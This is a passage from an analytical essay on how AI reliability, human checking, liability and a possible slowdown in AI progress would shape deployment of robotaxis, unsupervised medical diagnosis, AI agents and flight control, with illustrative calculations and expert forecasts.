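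The ranking doesn't follow general ability. In November Artificial Analysis placed Astra second among all models overall, yet it guessed far more often than either Gemini model. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave a reason in 2025. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They proposed telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting

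t / (1 − t)

points for each error. With t at 90%, a mistake costs nine points, so guessing pays only when the model is right more than nine times in ten.

OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions on one factual test correctly and 75% wrongly. A later model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%. Developers can therefore reduce some dangerous errors even if the models' ability stops improving, provided customers accept more refusals.

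Guessing less won't make an agent consistent. In 2024, τ-bench measured how often an agent succeeded at the same task eight times in a row. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try but fewer than 25% on all eight. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have managed all eight only 2% of the time, so there were some tasks it could do dependably. Rabanser and colleagues, who later used τ-bench as one of their benchmarks, found with models up to mid-2026 that accuracy has since improved much faster than this kind of consistency.

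Checking an agent's work catches errors but uses up some of the time the agent saves. Suppose an agent does a job that takes a person two hours, and one result in ten is so bad that the person has to start again. If checking takes half an hour, the person spends an average of 0.7 hours per job (0.5 + 0.1 × 2). If checking takes an hour and 45 minutes, the average is 1.95 hours, and the agent has saved almost nothing. Software is often quick to check because automated tests do much of the checking, while a legal opinion may take almost as long to check as to write.

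### Counting, falling back, checking and paying

The obstacles differ enough between fields that one forecast for "safety-critical AI" would mislead.

| Field | Can anyone count the failures? | Is there a safe fallback? | Can a human check in time? | Who is usually liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Injuries yes, deaths not yet | Usually, by stopping | Only after the car has stopped | The operating company |
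| Medical diagnosis | Slowly, and some errors never come to light | Often, by referring the patient or repeating a test | Usually, except in emergencies | The doctor or hospital |
| Airliners | Crashes yes, but they are too rare to test against | Only another system or the crew | Sometimes, within seconds | The airline and the manufacturer |
| AI agents | Only where someone inspects the work | For actions that people can undo | Yes, but at a cost | The company using the agent, though courts have decided few cases |

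Medicine looks easier than driving on two of these points, since a doctor can often take another day or ask for another test. But human checking is weaker than it appears. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified only 20% correctly when it was wrong. A hospital that relies on a doctor to catch the system's mistakes will therefore catch far fewer than the doctor's unaided accuracy would suggest.

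Relying on people to correct software errors has also failed in aviation, where the software was conventional. On Boeing's 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make the flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. EASA (2026) warns regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks whether the human's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong.

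People who use AI may also get worse at working without it. Researchers in Poland studied doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors later worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they started using it. The study was observational, so something else could explain part of the decline. If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume that when the system fails, its staff will perform as well as they did before they had it.

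Liability affects who is willing to let AI work without human supervision. The company behind IDx-DR accepts responsibility for its diagnoses, which makes it easier for a clinic without an eye specialist to use the product. The FAA likewise places responsibility on "the system designer and AI developer, not the AI itself", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. When a human supervises the system, that person and the company may share the blame. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had been using Autopilot.

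New EU liability rules will take effect before most of the safety duties. From 9 December 2026, a revised directive will hold software makers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if the victim can't prove negligence. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to begin in August 2026. The *National Law Review* reported in July that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

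The postponement gives developers more time and removes a possible reason for delay, but it doesn't give hospitals better evidence about the systems they are buying. Aviation gains little from it because the Act applies to aviation through EASA's own rules, which the agency has not finished writing.

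## How a slowdown would change deployment dates

Before a company can sell driverless rides or unsupervised diagnoses, its system has to be good enough, the company has to show that it is, and someone has to pay for the rollout. Slower progress in deep learning would mostly delay systems that aren't good enough yet. It would have little effect on Waymo's taxis on city streets, but a car that can drive anywhere could arrive a decade later than it otherwise would.

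### What a slowdown would hold back

Driving companies get some of their improvements from general AI research. Waymo trains very large "teacher" models and then smaller "student" models to imitate them, because the model in the car has to be small and fast. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) reports that students trained this way gain much more from scale. In a later post, Waymo (2026) says it benefits from the same scaling laws as language models. If making the teachers bigger stopped improving them, the students could at best match them.

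It is unclear how much a slowdown in language models would delay self-driving cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, treats it as an open question how much training on easily checked work, such as programming, improves other skills. If such training does little to improve driving, a slowdown in language models would have little effect on self-driving companies.

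Simulation depends on general AI more directly, because Waymo built its simulator on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The company expects the simulator to help it enter more markets, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). If such models stopped improving, Waymo would still have its current simulator and coding tools, and would lose only the time that better versions would have saved.

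Funding is a bigger risk. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). Even if Waymo accounted for the division's entire loss, that $21 billion would cover about two and a half years of losses at the same rate. The loan was also expensive, at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate (Dina, 2026, *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*), or about $260 million a year on top of the benchmark interest.

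Funding for driving doesn't always follow funding for AI in general. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI a month before ChatGPT appeared, shortly before investment in AI soared. In early December 2026, after chip shares had fallen for two months, Waymo was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, up from $126 billion in February, according to CFi.CN's *Waymo's valuation rises to $140 billion* (2026), a report in Chinese. Companies that haven't launched a service are more exposed to a drop in AI funding. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, an undated survey of industry leaders, estimates that an urban robotaxi needs more than $3 billion in software investment before it is ready for the market.

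A slowdown could also change what regulators will accept. California let Waymo's cars return to freeways in the summer after the company made corrections, but the cars kept entering closed lanes. The state now wants Waymo to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). Regulators who might accept a promised fix when they expect fast progress will want proof first if they expect little.

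A slowdown could raise or lower public acceptance of self-driving cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that people will expect the cars to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. But he thinks people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limits, so lower expectations might make them more tolerant of the cars' mistakes.

### What it would leave alone

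Waymo can enter new areas with the driving system it already has. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that the company provided 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Its state filing covered 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796 in the previous quarter, because the state had approved a larger service area. Many of those tracts may not have had any rides yet.

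In the same data, rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, and then rose to 357,000 in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the first freeway pause. Cars also drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier, possibly because the fleet had grown faster than demand. A better neural network would not put passengers in those cars, but it might reduce the need for remote help, which stayed at 4.9 requests per 1,000 miles in both quarters.

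Manufacturers can keep cutting the cost of the cars. The parts for a Chinese-made robotaxi should cost $35,000 to $40,000 in 2027, according to *China's lower tech costs poised to accelerate global robotaxi market* (Chen, 2026), which reports on Morgan Stanley research.

Fleets would also keep collecting data. According to *Autonomous vehicles at scale will come within three years* (Ang, 2026), more than 600,000 cars carry driver-assistance software from the Chinese company DeepRoute.ai, up from 300,000 in April. Neolix, which makes driverless delivery vans, has recorded 300 million kilometres. If a company's data kept doubling every eight months, as DeepRoute.ai's fleet did, and its failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the data, the failure rate would drop by about 40% a year with no new method. But no fleet can keep doubling that often for long, and once it stops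 growing, each further gain takes longer than the last.

Safety evidence also accumulates whether or not AI improves, since each mile driven adds to the record. Researchers are working on other ways to gather it. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for assessing how a car behaves before large-scale use.

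### Ten doublings, as an illustration

Suppose a car has a serious failure once every 100,000 miles and must reach one every 100 million before it can drive without supervision. These numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real car. The improvement is a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings. If each doubling takes d years, the wait is

years = d × log₂(target ÷ current)

| Pace of improvement | Starting at 100,000 miles per failure | Starting at 50 million | Starting at 200 million |
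|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling a year | 10 years | 1 year | Already there |
| One a year for five years, then one every two years | 15 years | 1 year | Already there |
| One every two years | 20 years | 2 years | Already there |

Halving the pace costs the weakest car ten years, the middle one a single year and the strongest nothing.

The company then has to prove that its cars meet the target. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, proving this with 95% confidence would take 300 million miles without a serious failure. A fleet of Waymo's size would drive that far in about 18 months. A newcomer with 100 cars, each driving 40,000 miles a year, would need 75 years. For a small company, fleet size can therefore matter more than the pace of AI progress.

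Nobody knows how fast self-driving cars are becoming more reliable. Karpathy estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, which means its reliability doubled between 1.3 and 2 times a year, but those were early nines. More recently, Hubbard's figures imply that Waymo's collisions in California fell from about 10 per million miles to 6 in one quarter. That count includes even the lightest contact, and Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has barely changed over several years.

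If the public insisted on cars ten times safer than the original target, the company would need another 3.3 doublings. Even the car that started at 200 million miles would then fall short, so a slowdown would delay it too.

### Three scenarios and four uses

In the most favourable scenario, gains continue at one doubling a year. In another, each unit of compute yields smaller gains, but developers sustain progress by spending more. Wiblin expects this to become harder after 2030, because the AI industry will by then be using a huge share of the world's chips. The middle row of the illustration, where the pace halves after five years, fits that case. In the worst scenario, gains and funding both stop.

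The table applies these scenarios from the end of 2026. Its dates are rough and depend on the assumptions explained below it.

| Use | Gains continue | Gains per unit fall, spending grows | Gains and funding stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in approved cities | Already in service; permits, cars and demand set the pace | Almost no change | Services survive where someone will cover their losses |
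| Private cars that drive anywhere | About 2036, plus time to prove safety | About 2041, plus the same | No date without a new method |
| Diagnosis without a physician's check | Early 2030s at best for broad use | Little change if today's models are good enough | Trials of existing models continue if hospitals pay |
| AI in flight control | Around 2050 for fully autonomous airliners | Little change | Later, if research on certification also loses funding |

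A slowdown in AI progress would affect robotaxis least because they already cause far fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where they operate. It would delay their return to freeways and their move into snowy cities, but a loss of funding would do more harm. Cruise's robotaxi service ended when General Motors stopped paying for it, even though the cars' driving had not gotten worse.

A private car that drives anywhere needs all the missing doublings, because its maker can't keep it out of difficult places. It also has to manage with far less remote help than a robotaxi. At Waymo's California rate, a car driven 12,000 miles a year would need help about 59 times, so a manufacturer with a million cars would have to answer about 59 million requests a year. A setback for robotaxis could also delay private cars if, as Borucki (2026) argues in *Why the Robotaxi rulebook will shape the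 future of private-car autonomy*, robotaxi rules will influence the rules for private cars.

For medical diagnosis, deployment dates depend more on trials. If a trial of unsupervised diagnosis began in January 2027 and took as long as the Swedish breast-screening trial, it would report in late 2031. Slower progress would not change that date if today's models are accurate enough to test. If they first need two more years of improvement at the current pace, halving that pace would delay the results by another two years. Narrow products such as IDx-DR are already in use.

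Certification is the main obstacle to using learned systems in flight control, and even EASA's date of around 2050 depends on regulators finding ways to approve them. A slowdown would matter mainly if it left researchers without AI's help in finding those ways.

### Whether a plateau would make deployment safer

If AI stopped improving for a while, engineers could test a system for years without a better one replacing it. Suppose a robotaxi company with Waymo's mileage releases a major new version every six months. Each version would drive about 100 million miles, but it would need to drive 275 million without a death to show that its fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. A version that stayed in service for three years would drive about 600 million miles.

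Courts, regulators and professional bodies would also have time to catch up. Wiblin makes a broader version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual job. He thinks that even if AGI arrived as late as 2036, society would have very little time to prepare for such a large shock.

A company can freeze its own software and test that version thoroughly, as aircraft makers do, even while the rest of the field advances. But a robotaxi company that froze its software for three years might fall behind its rivals. A plateau would remove that commercial pressure, and so would a rule requiring every company to prove each major version safe before using it.

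A plateau could also leave flawed systems in service. If Waymo's engineers could not teach its cars to recognize closed freeway lanes, regulators could only keep restricting where the cars drive. A hospital might keep using software with known weaknesses because it expected no better replacement. Even a system that was safe when regulators approved it can become less safe as cities rebuild roads and hospitals buy new scanners, so it would still need updates and new tests.

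A delay could also lead to more road deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars would have halved the death rate on a tenth of the miles Americans drive, each year of delay would mean about 2,000 more deaths. In most of the scenarios that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modeled in 2017, introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Their estimate assumes that the cars are safer, but driverless cars have not yet driven enough miles to establish that they reduce deaths.

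A plateau would help most where systems are more capable than the evidence yet shows, as may be true in medical diagnosis. It would do more harm where systems still can't do the job. A car that misses one closed lane in a hundred would remain unacceptable even if engineers measured its error rate more precisely. And if funding stopped along with progress, fewer companies could afford the tests that are the main benefit of a plateau.

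### What forecasters expect

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 339 experts on AI, economics and policy how soon driverless cars would spread. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). On average, the experts saw a 28% chance that AI progress would level off near its 2025 state.

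Dan Mayland, a forecaster with an unusually accurate record, expected slower growth at first. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he put the share at 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, while the median expert's figure for 2027 was 7.3%. He started from 0.27% in late 2024 and assumed that the share would double every year:

0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%

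One year without growth would cut Mayland's 2030 figure to about 8.6%. He named an accident followed by a regulatory backlash as a possible cause, and California's freeway ban is a mild version of that.

Mayland suspected that other experts tied driverless cars too closely to AI progress. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly as abilities improve but discharges slowly as companies deal with one city and one set of regulations after another.

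Events since then favour his view. AI advanced quickly in 2026. In May, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed mathematical conjecture, as Wiblin reports. Robotaxis did not advance as quickly. To reach the experts' figure for 2027, robotaxis' share of trips would have to triple every year, but Waymo's California rides grew by half in the year to September 2026. Waymo probably grew faster nationally because it also opened in new cities, but California is its largest market.

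The experts in McKinsey's survey also expected later deployment than in the 2023 survey. They moved their forecasts from 2029 to 2030 for large-scale robotaxi services around the world, from 2031 to 2032 for self-driving trucks, and from 2030 to 2032 for urban pilots of private level 4 cars. General-purpose AI improved quickly between the two surveys, but the dates still slipped and the estimated costs of the more advanced systems rose. The respondents named high costs as the biggest obstacle, ahead of regulation and liability.

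Several market forecasts depend mainly on companies building and financing more cars. Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* projects that the number of robotaxis in the United States will grow from about 1,500 at the time of writing to 35,000 in 2030, with 8% of the rideshare market. Malinga's *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (2026) reports that the research firm Berg Insight expects the world's fleet to grow from 6,500 at the end of 2025 to 1.53 million in 2036, or about 64% a year. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) forecasts large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, and reports that the costs of software, infrastructure and expansion are slowing deployment.

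Industry executives are more optimistic. On 2 December 2026, Liu Xuan of DeepRoute.ai predicted large-scale driverless operation within three years, with more data used to handle rare situations. James Peng, who runs the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, expects robotaxis to be widespread within five years and considers the technology problem "pretty much already solved" (Tsui, 2026, *Pony.ai’s CEO thinks robotaxis will be widespread within five years*). If they are right, a slowdown in general AI would hardly delay deployment. But both men sell the technology, and Musk's record of missed self-driving predictions is a reason to discount such dates.

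Access will probably spread unevenly. *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* (isinlor and casens, 2020), a page on the forecasting platform Metaculus, listed forecasts from November 2025 for a related question about when Americans would have access to level 4 or 5 driving. The median dates were October 2028 for 5% of Americans, December 2030 for 10% and May 2034 for 20%. Only 12 people had contributed, so these dates deserve little weight.

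Forecasts for cars that can drive anywhere should depend most on AI progress, and they are the least certain. In early 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* was November 2029 for commercial level 5 cars, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to May 2036. A small, undated market, Manifold's *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?*, gave a 45% chance by 2030. Both are earlier than the illustration's date of 2036, so they imply faster improvement, a better starting point or a lower standard of safety. McKinsey's respondents were more cautious, and about half expected most private cars in 2035 to offer only advanced assistance that a driver must still supervise.

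Even after self-driving cars go on sale, most people will keep the cars they have. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, Litman (2026) estimates that half of new vehicles will be autonomous in 2045 at the earliest, and half of all vehicles on the road in 2060. He bases this on how slowly earlier vehicle technologies spread, and notes that a much faster transition would require scrapping many working cars.
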